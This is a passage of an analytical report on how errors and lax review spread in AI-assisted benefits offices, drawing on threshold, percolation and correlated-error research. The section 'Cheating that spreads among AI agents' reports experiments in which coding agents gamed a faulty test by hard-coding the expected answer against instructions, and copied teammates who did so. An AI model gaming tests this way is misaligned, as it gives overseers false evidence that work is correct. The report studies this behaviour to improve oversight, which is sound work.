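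Checking every new decision, but only two steps back, would be safe only if the reviewer had been there from the start, when the first decision to follow A would have exposed it. The proof that errors survive assumes a checking frequency below 100 per cent only so that a couple of unchecked decisions can build on an error. An office with years of old records already has many such errors, and the rest of the proof holds even if every new decision triggers a check. In the simple model, going back five steps would eventually remove these old errors. An AI reviewer would have to read at most three more decisions each time, which may take little extra work if the records show what each decision followed. The office could also shorten the chains by making caseworkers start from the law, so that two steps reach everything a decision rests on.

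Three AI systems could vote on the claim without checking any earlier decisions if each worked from the evidence and the law. If each vote went wrong 5 per cent of the time, the error rate would stay near 5.9 per cent no matter how many rounds followed. But if all three systems relied on decision E, they would probably all repeat A's misreading.

In Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's model, many overlapping local tests can together settle a large network, so shallow checks are not a weakness in themselves. The danger is a reviewer that certifies more than it has tested. An AI reviewer that has read only D and E can report that F is consistent with them, but it should abstain on whether F is lawful because it can't tell.

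All three approaches assume that checking work that contains an error will reveal it. In the growing tree, a checker who reaches a mistake always sees it, and in the network of verifiers, only correct work passes a check. Voting exposes a mistake only when the other inputs disagree with it, so it misses a mistake that the other inputs share.

Brandenberger and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing checks to miss mistakes at random. Their guarantee still holds if the check frequency multiplied by the chance of catching a mistake reaches the required level. For one source and a required level of 6/7, a reviewer who caught 90 per cent of mistakes would have to check just over 95 per cent of new items. A reviewer who caught 80 per cent could not meet the condition even by checking everything, although that does not prove that errors would survive. An office would therefore need to measure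 the catch rate for old sources as well as for new drafts. Each check must also have an independent chance of catching the mistake, which is doubtful when the same AI model rereads the same text.

The memo that introduced the wrong rule in the benefits office was only two steps above every decision, so an AI reviewer that checked all 4,500 decisions to a depth of two would have reached it 4,500 times. If the reviewer had treated the memo as the authority on the law, it would still have approved every decision.

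## Predicting when offices copy one another's reliance on AI

Review can also weaken when a habit spreads from one office to another. Suppose caseworkers in one benefits office start approving AI drafts without reading them, so their catch rate falls. If neighbouring offices pick up the habit, catch rates fall across the agency, and a branching ratio that was well below 1 could rise above 1 in many offices at once.

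A practice like this spreads differently from an error. A caseworker who copies a wrong template picks up its error no matter how many other offices use a correct one. But a manager deciding whether staff may skip reading drafts will probably look at what other offices do, and has a reason to hold back if ten of them still read every draft. Threshold models describe such decisions by giving each person or office an adoption threshold, the fraction of its contacts that must have adopted a practice before it does.

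### One person in a crowd of a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

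Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is one with somebody whose threshold is two, which raises the average threshold by only 0.01. The instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends.

If the 100 people were managers deciding whether to let staff approve drafts unread, every manager in one agency would end up allowing it, leaving no real review, while only one manager would allow it in an almost identical agency. An inspector might wrongly conclude that the managers in the first agency cared less about accuracy.

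If everyone can see everyone else, and a share r of the group has adopted the practice, the share in the next round is the share of people whose threshold is r or less. Repeating this step until the share stops changing gives the final outcome. Granovetter applies this calculation to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread of the thresholds, measured by their standard deviation, rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters climbs gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. Because the average threshold is the same in both cases, a survey of managers' average willingness to skip the reading would not be enough to tell them apart.

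Even knowing the full distribution of thresholds may not be enough to predict the outcome. Suppose a crowd of 100 gathers at random in a large city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common. There is a 37 per cent chance that the crowd contains no instigator (someone with a threshold of zero), and a 14 per cent chance that it contains one instigator but nobody with a threshold of one per cent. About half of all crowds drawn from this city therefore produce no rioters or only one. Similarly, an agency that tried out an AI tool in one region and saw no copying would have learned little about the next region.

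### When one office can tip many

Officials usually know what happens in only a few other offices. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) captures this limit by placing the thresholds on a network, where each node's state depends only on those of its contacts.

Suppose every office has a threshold of 0.18. One adopter among five contacts is 20 per cent, which exceeds the threshold, but one among six is only about 17 per cent. A single adopter can therefore lead any office with up to five contacts to adopt. Watts calls such nodes vulnerable.

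When a practice starts in one office of a large random network, hardly any other office has two adopting contacts in the early stages. The practice can spread at first only through vulnerable offices, so the question becomes whether those offices form a connected group that runs through the whole network. This is a percolation problem, and the calculation resembles the one for κ. A forecaster follows a random link and counts the onward links from the office it reaches, but counts none if that office has more than five contacts. A large cascade is possible if the average is above 1:

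(sum, for k from 1 to 5, of k(k − 1) × share of offices with k contacts) / z > 1

Here z is the average number of contacts. If the links are random, the number of contacts per office follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events. In that distribution, k(k − 1) times the share of offices with k contacts equals z² times the share with k − 2 contacts. The condition then simplifies to:

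z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) > 1

The second factor is the chance that a Poisson count with an average of z is three or less.

| Average contacts (z) | Offices with at most five contacts | z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3) | Large cascade possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.98 | No |
| 2 | 98% | 1.71 | Yes |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 | Yes |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 | Yes |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 | No |
| 8 | 19% | 0.34 | No |

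The condition holds when z is between about 1.02 and 5.8. Below that range, the network is too fragmented for the practice to spread far. Above it, the practice reaches many offices, but most have so many contacts that a single adopter has little influence on them. With an average of six contacts, 45 per cent of offices are still vulnerable, but links are more likely to lead to well-connected offices, and the vulnerable ones have few links through which to pass the practice on. Adding a link can therefore stop a practice from spreading in this model, whereas it never stops an error from spreading in the percolation model.

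An agency would also get different warnings at the two ends of the range. Near the lower end, cascades come in all sizes, so the agency would probably see some medium-sized ones first. Near the upper end, almost every cascade dies out immediately, but a rare one reaches nearly the whole network. Once the vulnerable offices have adopted the practice, better-connected offices see several adopters and adopt it too. In one set of 1,000 trials that Watts ran near the upper end, only one trial produced a large cascade, and it covered the entire network. An agency in this position could watch hundreds of local shortcuts fail to spread and wrongly conclude that its offices don't copy one another.

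Watts chose the threshold of 0.18 as an illustration, and the forecast is sensitive to it. At 0.21, one contact can tip an office only if it has four or fewer contacts, and the upper limit on z falls from 5.8 to about 3.9. Above 0.25, no value of z allows a large cascade from a single office if the links are random. Watts also found that varying the thresholds around the same average makes large cascades possible over a wider range of z.

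The model also assumes that nobody abandons the practice and that it starts in very few places. The second assumption fails when a ministry switches on an AI tool in a third of its offices on the same day. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* reports that large cascades occur at any threshold if there are enough initial adopters, so someone relying on Watts's condition could wrongly judge such a rollout safe.

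### Central offices as barriers

In the percolation model, a few very well-connected nodes make it easier for errors to spread. But Watts found that networks with very uneven numbers of contacts were less vulnerable to the spread of practices that start at a random node, because well-connected nodes adopt a practice only after many of their contacts have.

In *Compounding Vulnerability*, Cachero (2026) measured how much hubs protect the rest of a network. In simulated networks of 2,000 nodes with a threshold of 0.22, a practice starting at a random node reached 0.9 per cent of the network on average. After Cachero removed the best-connected tenth of the nodes, the average rose to 23 per cent. In a related experiment, Cachero left the hubs in place but let them adopt the practice once a single contact had, and the average rose to about 95 per cent.

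This protection exists only in a narrow range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0.10, most nodes adopt the practice easily anyway, and removing the hubs cut the average cascade from 90 to 43 per cent because it removed many of the routes by which the practice spread.

Removing the hubs also raised the percolation threshold from 17 to 78 per cent. Cachero counts this as damage because the network holds together less well, but it would help an agency that wanted to contain errors. Closing a central office that all the others consult could therefore stop errors from passing between the remaining offices, but make those offices more likely to copy a bad habit.

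A well-connected office protects the network from a practice only until it adopts the practice itself. Watts calculates that a practice is more likely to set off a large cascade if it starts at a well-connected node. Near the edges of the range in which large cascades can occur, the chance is roughly proportional to the node's number of contacts. If a well-connected headquarters is the first to approve drafts unread, the habit is therefore more likely to spread widely than if it had started in an office with fewer contacts.

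### How large a minority tips a group

Experiments on tipping measure the critical mass, the share of a whole group that must be committed to a new practice before most of the others switch to it. This differs from the adoption threshold, which concerns the contacts of one person or office.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues randomly assigned 194 people to ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people instructed to keep using a different name.

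In the five groups where these people made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the others had switched by the end. In the five where they made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single person, and only the larger one succeeded. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent, so the tipping point lay between 21 and 25 per cent. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal value, and their model predicts a lower tipping point for people with short memories.

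The critical mass varies far more among language models. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with groups of 24 agents, built on four models, in which each agent could see its last five rounds. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that the critical mass in those games ranged from 2 to 67 per cent depending on the model. It also depended on which name the group already used, because groups drifted towards some names more readily than others, even when single agents had shown no preference.

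In those experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues instead gave 10,000 simulated agents fixed contacts. They based each agent's behaviour on records of how four language models choose between two words, given the contents of their memory. They then placed the committed agents in different parts of the network.

| Where the committed agents sit | Median critical mass, very uneven network | Median critical mass, more even network |
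|---|---|---|
| Best-connected nodes | 3% | 6% |
| Random nodes | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected nodes | 35% | 15% |

The ranking of starting points is more reliable than the percentages. In every condition, starting with the best-connected nodes required a committed minority no larger than starting with random ones. But the medians combine very different cases. In 15 conditions the existing convention collapsed without any committed agents, and in 27 others the minority had to be at least 95 per cent of the population.

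Players in all these games score points by matching a partner, whereas an office that reads its AI drafts loses nothing directly when a neighbouring office stops reading its own. Pressure to match could still arise, for example if the ministry ranks offices by the number of cases they close. A forecaster can conclude from these experiments that tipping points exist and that central adopters matter most, but none of the percentages is an estimate for a benefits agency.

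### Groups with one dominant member

A claim about AI agents seems to give central offices another kind of protective role. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, studied Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Most of its discussions were broadcasts, in which one prominent agent posted and others replied but did not otherwise interact. They argue that such groups suppress abrupt contagion, because behaviour changes suddenly only when several members of a group reinforce one another.

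Simulations of 100 agents illustrate the role of reinforcement. In one version, agents met in pairs, and each meeting with an adopter gave a small chance of adoption. In another, they met in threes, and an agent could adopt only when both of the others already had. When 5 per cent of agents started as adopters, about 91 per cent ended up as adopters in the version with pairs, but only 2 per cent did in the version with groups of three. When 15 per cent started as adopters, the final share in groups of three rose to 97 per cent. The jump occurs because an agent has to meet two adopters at once, which becomes nine times as likely when the share of adopters triples.

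These simulations compare pairs with groups of equals, so they don't test the effect of a dominant member. That part of the claim rests on an equation that Lu and colleagues fitted to Moltbook and to human networks. When they varied the equation's uncertain settings, abrupt change was possible among people at a conference but not on Moltbook in only 31 per cent of cases. In the same equation, one-to-one spread is stronger when some agents have far more contacts than others.

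Even if the claim is right, a headquarters that dominates every meeting might prevent a sudden shift among its branches without preventing a practice from spreading. The pairs in the simulation show that a practice can reach almost everyone without a sudden shift.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

The closest experimental evidence on bad practices comes from AI agents that write software. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade workarounds. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the answer the faulty test required.

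Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, which comes close to measuring a threshold. One accepted cheat raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents who cheated from 9 to 86 per cent, and three raised it to 94 per cent. For gpt-5.6-terra, the share rose from 17 per cent to 58 per cent with one and 68 per cent with three. So one example was enough for most agents of either model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Given these differences, an agency's choice of model could matter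 more than the shape of its network.

The honest agents' behaviour also affected how many others cheated. When one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated. After a teammate posted a warning about the faulty test, 12 did, and after two warnings, two did. In Watts's model, a contact who hasn't adopted the practice only dilutes the influence of those who have. A better model of an agency would distinguish between a neighbouring office that quietly reads its drafts and one that complains about offices that don't.

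Warnings were much less effective when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82 per cent of warned agents then cheated anyway. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. This may be partly because the record showed agents how to pass a test that no correct code could pass. Caseworkers don't need an example to learn how to approve a draft without reading it, so this result may not apply well to offices.

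Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent was told to cheat in every round and 64 were told to submit correct code. No labels showed which work had passed. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating grew from 11 per cent of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later, compared with 12 per cent when they posted warnings. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so cheating did not become the lasting habit that Watts's model would assume.

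Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours, so other conditions could have led neighbours to behave alike. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test was enough to raise cheating from zero to 14 per cent.

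### Offices that adopt together without copying

The same problem is much worse outside the laboratory, because offices in contact tend to be similar, and similar offices may adopt a practice at about the same time without influencing each other.

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) start with the example of Ian, who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him. They may instead be friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because they met through a shared love of roller coasters that comes from the same taste for thrills. Or the bridge may be collapsing under them both. Stopping Joey would tend to keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

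In a hypothetical agency, half of the offices have large backlogs and half don't. Each office has one partner, which has a backlog only if the office itself does, perhaps because their managers met at a workshop on backlogs. Each year, an office that still reads its drafts has a 60 per cent chance of stopping if it has a backlog and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Partners don't influence each other. Yet among the offices still reading their drafts after a year, 46 per cent of those whose partner has stopped will stop in the second year, compared with 18 per cent of the others. To an analyst who didn't know about the backlogs, this would look like strong contagion, and the partner would have stopped first in every apparent case of copying.

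Shalizi and Thomas prove that this is a general problem. If a hidden trait affects both who is in contact with whom and what they do, researchers can't separate influence from similarity by observation alone without strong further assumptions. Shalizi and Thomas also note Manski's related 1993 result that researchers usually can't tell from data how far individuals respond to the average behaviour of their group.

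Shared circumstances cause the same confusion even when the offices are not alike. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. A ministry might order twenty offices to use an AI drafting tool, or cut their budgets so that nobody has time to read the drafts. The offices would change together, and a map of the changes could look like a cascade. A forecaster who fitted Watts's model to it would recommend persuading the best-connected office to resume reading its drafts. That would do nothing for the other nineteen, but restoring their budgets might help.

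### What a randomised rollout could settle

One approach is to compare offices that match on everything the analyst can measure. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a careful study that matched users of an online service on 46 characteristics before estimating influence. Any trait missing from the 46 could still have affected both friendships and adoption. A study of offices could easily include backlogs and budgets, but would have difficulty including a manager's attitude to risk.

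Another approach, which Shalizi and Thomas credit to Elwert and Christakis, compares a contact who could exert influence with one who is equally similar but couldn't. If an office's behaviour follows its partner's more closely than that of a similar office it has no dealings with, the difference is probably due to influence. This works only if both comparison offices are equally similar to the first.

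With a randomised rollout, the analyst would not have to measure how similar the offices are. The ministry would draw lots to decide which offices receive an AI drafting tool first, then track how often the offices still waiting for it approve other work unread. If unread approvals rise more in waiting offices whose contacts have the tool, hidden similarity is an unlikely explanation, because the tool was assigned at random. The analyst would have to compare offices with the same number of contacts, since an office with ten contacts is more likely to have one with the tool than an office with two. Centola and colleagues used the same principle to assign people to groups, and Vaid used it to assign records to agents.

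Such a trial randomises which offices get the tool, not which ones approve drafts unread, so it can't show whether neighbours copied that habit or simply heard that the ministry now trusted AI. An agency may also have too few offices to rule out chance. If ten of 20 offices with a winning contact took up the habit, against five of 20 without one, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Linked offices are not independent cases, which weakens the evidence further.

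The threshold models themselves imply the most serious limit on what a trial can predict. A trial measures influence while only a few offices have the tool, but Granovetter's crowd example shows that a group may barely react to its first few adopters and then adopt entirely after one more joins. The trial might therefore find almost no copying when a tenth of the offices use the tool, yet provide little evidence about what would happen at a third.

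## Allowing for reviewers that make the same mistakes

Offices that all use one AI model can go wrong together, just as offices hit by the same budget cut can change together. Suppose the benefits office scraps its template and has one AI system draft every decision directly from the law and a second check every draft against the law. No decision draws on another, so an error can't spread from one decision to another and the branching ratio is zero. But both systems run on the same model, which misapplies the rule on averaging irregular earnings. The drafter gets about 40 decisions a month wrong, and the reviewer approves all of them.

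The misreading is a common cause of the wrong decisions, because each of them comes directly from the AI model. A percolation model that treats reviews as independent will not account for it.

### What repairing the source fixes

Correcting the model's instructions would fix any drafts still waiting but not the decisions the office had already issued, just as correcting the template left 355 wrong decisions on file. If a caseworker cites an issued decision as a precedent, the misreading can spread to cases that the AI systems never handled. A forecaster can distinguish a common cause from an error that other records have incorporated by repairing the source, rerunning everything that depends on it and counting what is still wrong.

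A shared model can also help errors spread, by lowering the catch rate. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a formula from research on software reliability to AI systems that write and check code:

share of work wrong and approved = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the drafter tends to make errors in the same cases where the reviewer tends to miss them. Suppose one case in ten involves irregular earnings. The drafter is wrong in 55 per cent of those cases and 5 per cent of the rest, an average of 10 per cent. The reviewer misses 92 per cent of errors in irregular cases and 12 per cent in the rest, an average of 20 per cent across all cases. In total, 5.6 per cent of decisions are wrong and approved, compared with the 2 per cent obtained by multiplying the averages. The figure is higher because most of the drafter's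 errors are in irregular cases, where the reviewer misses nearly all of them.

The reviewer therefore catches 44 per cent of the drafter's errors rather than 80 per cent. In the earlier worked example, where κ is 8 and the uptake probability is 0.25, the lower catch rate would raise R from 0.4 to 1.12. An office that tested its reviewer by planting errors evenly across all cases would measure a catch rate of 80 per cent and wrongly conclude that errors die out.

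The same problem on a larger scale is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm or on several that make the same mistakes. Suppose forty offices each have a 5 per cent chance of misreading a new rule. If they use unrelated systems, two offices misread it on average, and there is practically no chance that all forty do. If they share one system, the average is still two, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all forty misread the rule and a 95 per cent chance that none do. Comparing offices would not expose the mistake, because they would all agree.

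### What a second and third reviewer add

Suppose three reviewers vote on each decision, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7 per cent of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.1 per cent. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8 per cent of the time.

Suppose that all three err together in 5 per cent of cases. To keep each reviewer's total at 10 per cent, each must err independently in about 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases. At least two do so in 0.8 per cent of those cases, so the majority is wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time overall. That is still less often than a single reviewer, but about twice as often as when all the reviewers' errors are independent.

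The effective number of reviewers expresses this loss as a smaller group of independent reviewers. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of N reviewers, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Correlation makes the variance of their average error 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large as it would be if they were independent, so:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

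In the second example ρ is about 0.47, and the three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent reviewers. Ten reviewers with a ρ of 0.679 are equivalent to 10/7.11, or about 1.4. Hiring more would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 for this ρ.

The formula describes the reviewers' average error and can mislead about how often the majority is wrong. Suppose each of three reviewers is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and each pair is wrong together in 5 per cent. The effective number of reviewers is then 1.6, however the overlaps are distributed. If the overlaps all fall on the same cases, the majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If each pair overlaps on different cases, the majority is wrong 15 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer.

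Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a related gap in real data. All 67 models tested were wrong on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2 per cent), whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 per cent. Voting can't produce the right answer when every voter is wrong. However, 17 problems is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of them.

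### How alike AI models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often.

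Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have received no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Not all of this is error, since good reviewers would also agree to reject people who didn't fit the job.

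The correlation of 0.679 comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues' *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). They ran four small open models repeatedly on questions with one true and one false answer, and averaged the correlation between runs of the same model. They also had ten copies of one model bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market, whose prices combine the traders' views. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy alone, a difference within the margin of error. Markets with 40 copies did no better. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than they would be in other work.

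The figures are even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. But an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters answered 50 per cent to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they shared no false beliefs. The correlations therefore reflect both shared bias and the unpredictability of events.

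Software allows a cleaner test, because researchers can run programs on identical inputs. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

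Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which caused more than half of all the single-program failures.

### Whether more capable models err more alike

Most of the evidence suggests that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that such models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after allowing for shared companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) grouped 130 models by performance, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that mistakes were more similar in the higher-performing groups.

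The pattern also appears in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers in 400 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 per cent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open models were right 66 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.20.

Code is an exception. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems and found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The stronger models seem to have avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. The study did not include the largest models available.

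Faulty answer keys could also create part of the trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 per cent of two-option questions, and two models make independent errors. If each model's true error rate is 30 per cent, their measured errors have a correlation of only 0.02. If it is 2 per cent, the correlation is 0.58, because most of the "errors" they share are correct answers that the key marks wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists mistakes in the answer key among the possible reasons that 15 models made similar errors in rough numerical estimates. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among their open models, but those models were so inaccurate that mistakes in the key had little effect.

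### When correlated reviewers are still the better choice

An office choosing reviewers cares about how many wrong decisions get through. Accurate reviewers can let fewer through than less accurate ones, even if they share more of their errors. The table shows how accurate three voting reviewers have to be for this to happen.

| Errors shared by all three | Each reviewer wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
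| None | 10% | 2.8% |
| None | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| None | 20% | 10.4% |
| Half | 10% | 5.8% |
| Half | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| All | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Three independent people who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time will reach a wrong majority decision 2.8 per cent of the time. Three AI reviewers that share half their errors match that when each is wrong 5.2 per cent of the time, and do better below that rate. Three identical AI reviewers would do better only if their error rate were below 2.8 per cent, and the office could save money by using just one. The 5.2 per cent threshold applies only if shared errors fall along with the rest. If the AI reviewers kept a shared blind spot covering 5 per cent of cases, their majority would be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, however much they improved elsewhere.

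In Hossain and colleagues' 400 comparisons, accuracy mattered far more than independence. The three strong models had an effective number of 1.4, but their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time. The five weaker models had an effective number of 2.8 and were right 70.5 per cent of the time. The strong models lost their advantage on a second set of 300 comparisons about safety, where their accuracy averaged 71 per cent. Their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the weaker models, a difference of three comparisons.

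A single good reviewer can also beat a large panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right. An office that has old cases settled by a tribunal could test reviewers on them to find the best one before paying for a panel.

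### Mixing model families

Using models from different developers reduces correlation. In Begin and colleagues' experiment, the correlation was 0.679 between runs of one model and 0.40 between different models, which makes ten reviewers equivalent to 2.2 independent ones instead of 1.4. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Voting among programs from different models achieved 44 per cent, but no combination beat the best single model.

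Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together, the models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02 per cent of such cases.

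Lower correlation may also do little to reduce the errors that two reviewers both accept. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used readings of 15 open models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of taking the readings, that share rose slightly.

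Their formula explains why. If two reviewers each accept a share p of false claims, the share that both accept is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 20 per cent, cutting ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers that share from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Cutting p to 15 per cent, with ρ still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.8 per cent. An office that chose a less accurate reviewer for the sake of variety could easily end up worse off.

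Choosing models by measured differences may work better than choosing by brand. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models structured their answers to unrelated questions, then picked groups of five that differed most. Majority votes in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 in equally capable groups. The improvement is real, but the models' errors were still far from independent.

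Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An office could ask two reviewers separately whether a claimant's average earnings are above the limit and whether they are at or below it. If both reviewers say yes to both questions, they must share an error. The check misses shared errors that don't produce contradictory answers, such as when two models both apply the highest-week rule.

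### Keeping people in the review

People learn from different experience than AI models do, so they may share fewer of a model's mistakes than another model would, but none of these studies measured how often AI reviewers and caseworkers make the same mistakes. Kohli estimated that ten human judgments were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. However, Kohli drew the human answers from a pool instead of following individual people, and treated the majority view of that pool as the correct answer. People also make the same mistakes as one another, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

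People may even share an AI model's biases without having used it. Spiro compared forecasting errors across five topics and found that, before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, human forecasts were already too high or too low in much the same pattern as the models' forecasts. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, though five topics are too few to be sure.

Spiro also tested whether AI bias had reached human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but once Spiro allowed for the crowd and the models both moving towards the truth, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out such influence. Its participants were skilled forecasters who were much more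 accurate than the models. Caseworkers with less time and confidence might defer more.

Ghanem argues that an office can easily destroy a person's independence by showing them the AI verdict first. Suppose an AI reviewer is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a caseworker in 10 per cent. If they judge separately and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases. If the caseworker reads the AI verdict first and accepts 80 per cent of its mistakes, both are wrong in 4 per cent. Asking for the caseworker's judgment before revealing the verdict takes more time but prevents the verdict from influencing that judgment.

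The office also has to let that opinion affect the decision. If two copies of one model and a caseworker vote on each decision, the copies will nearly always outvote a caseworker who disagrees. Sending every disagreement to a senior official would make better use of the caseworker, but in the example with separate judgments, the official would have to review 14 per cent of decisions.

Some checks need neither a person nor a second language model. A simple program that averages earnings with a fixed formula would not share the AI model's misreading of the law. But it would repeat the mistake in the original memo if its programmer had worked from that memo.

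## Telling error spread from overload and lost skill

Even a reviewer who shares none of the drafter's blind spots needs time to read each case and enough skill to recognise a mistake. If either runs short, an office can suddenly become unreliable even though no error has spread from one case to another. Its records might look much like those of an office that had crossed a percolation threshold, but it would need a different remedy.

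### When cases arrive faster than reviewers can read them

Suppose a team can review 100 cases a day. Cases arrive at random times, and most are quick to review while a few take much longer. If review times follow an exponential distribution, a standard model of this pattern, a case takes an average of 1/(100 − arrivals per day) days from arrival to the end of its review.

| Cases arriving per day | Average delay |
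|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 100 or more | No steady level |

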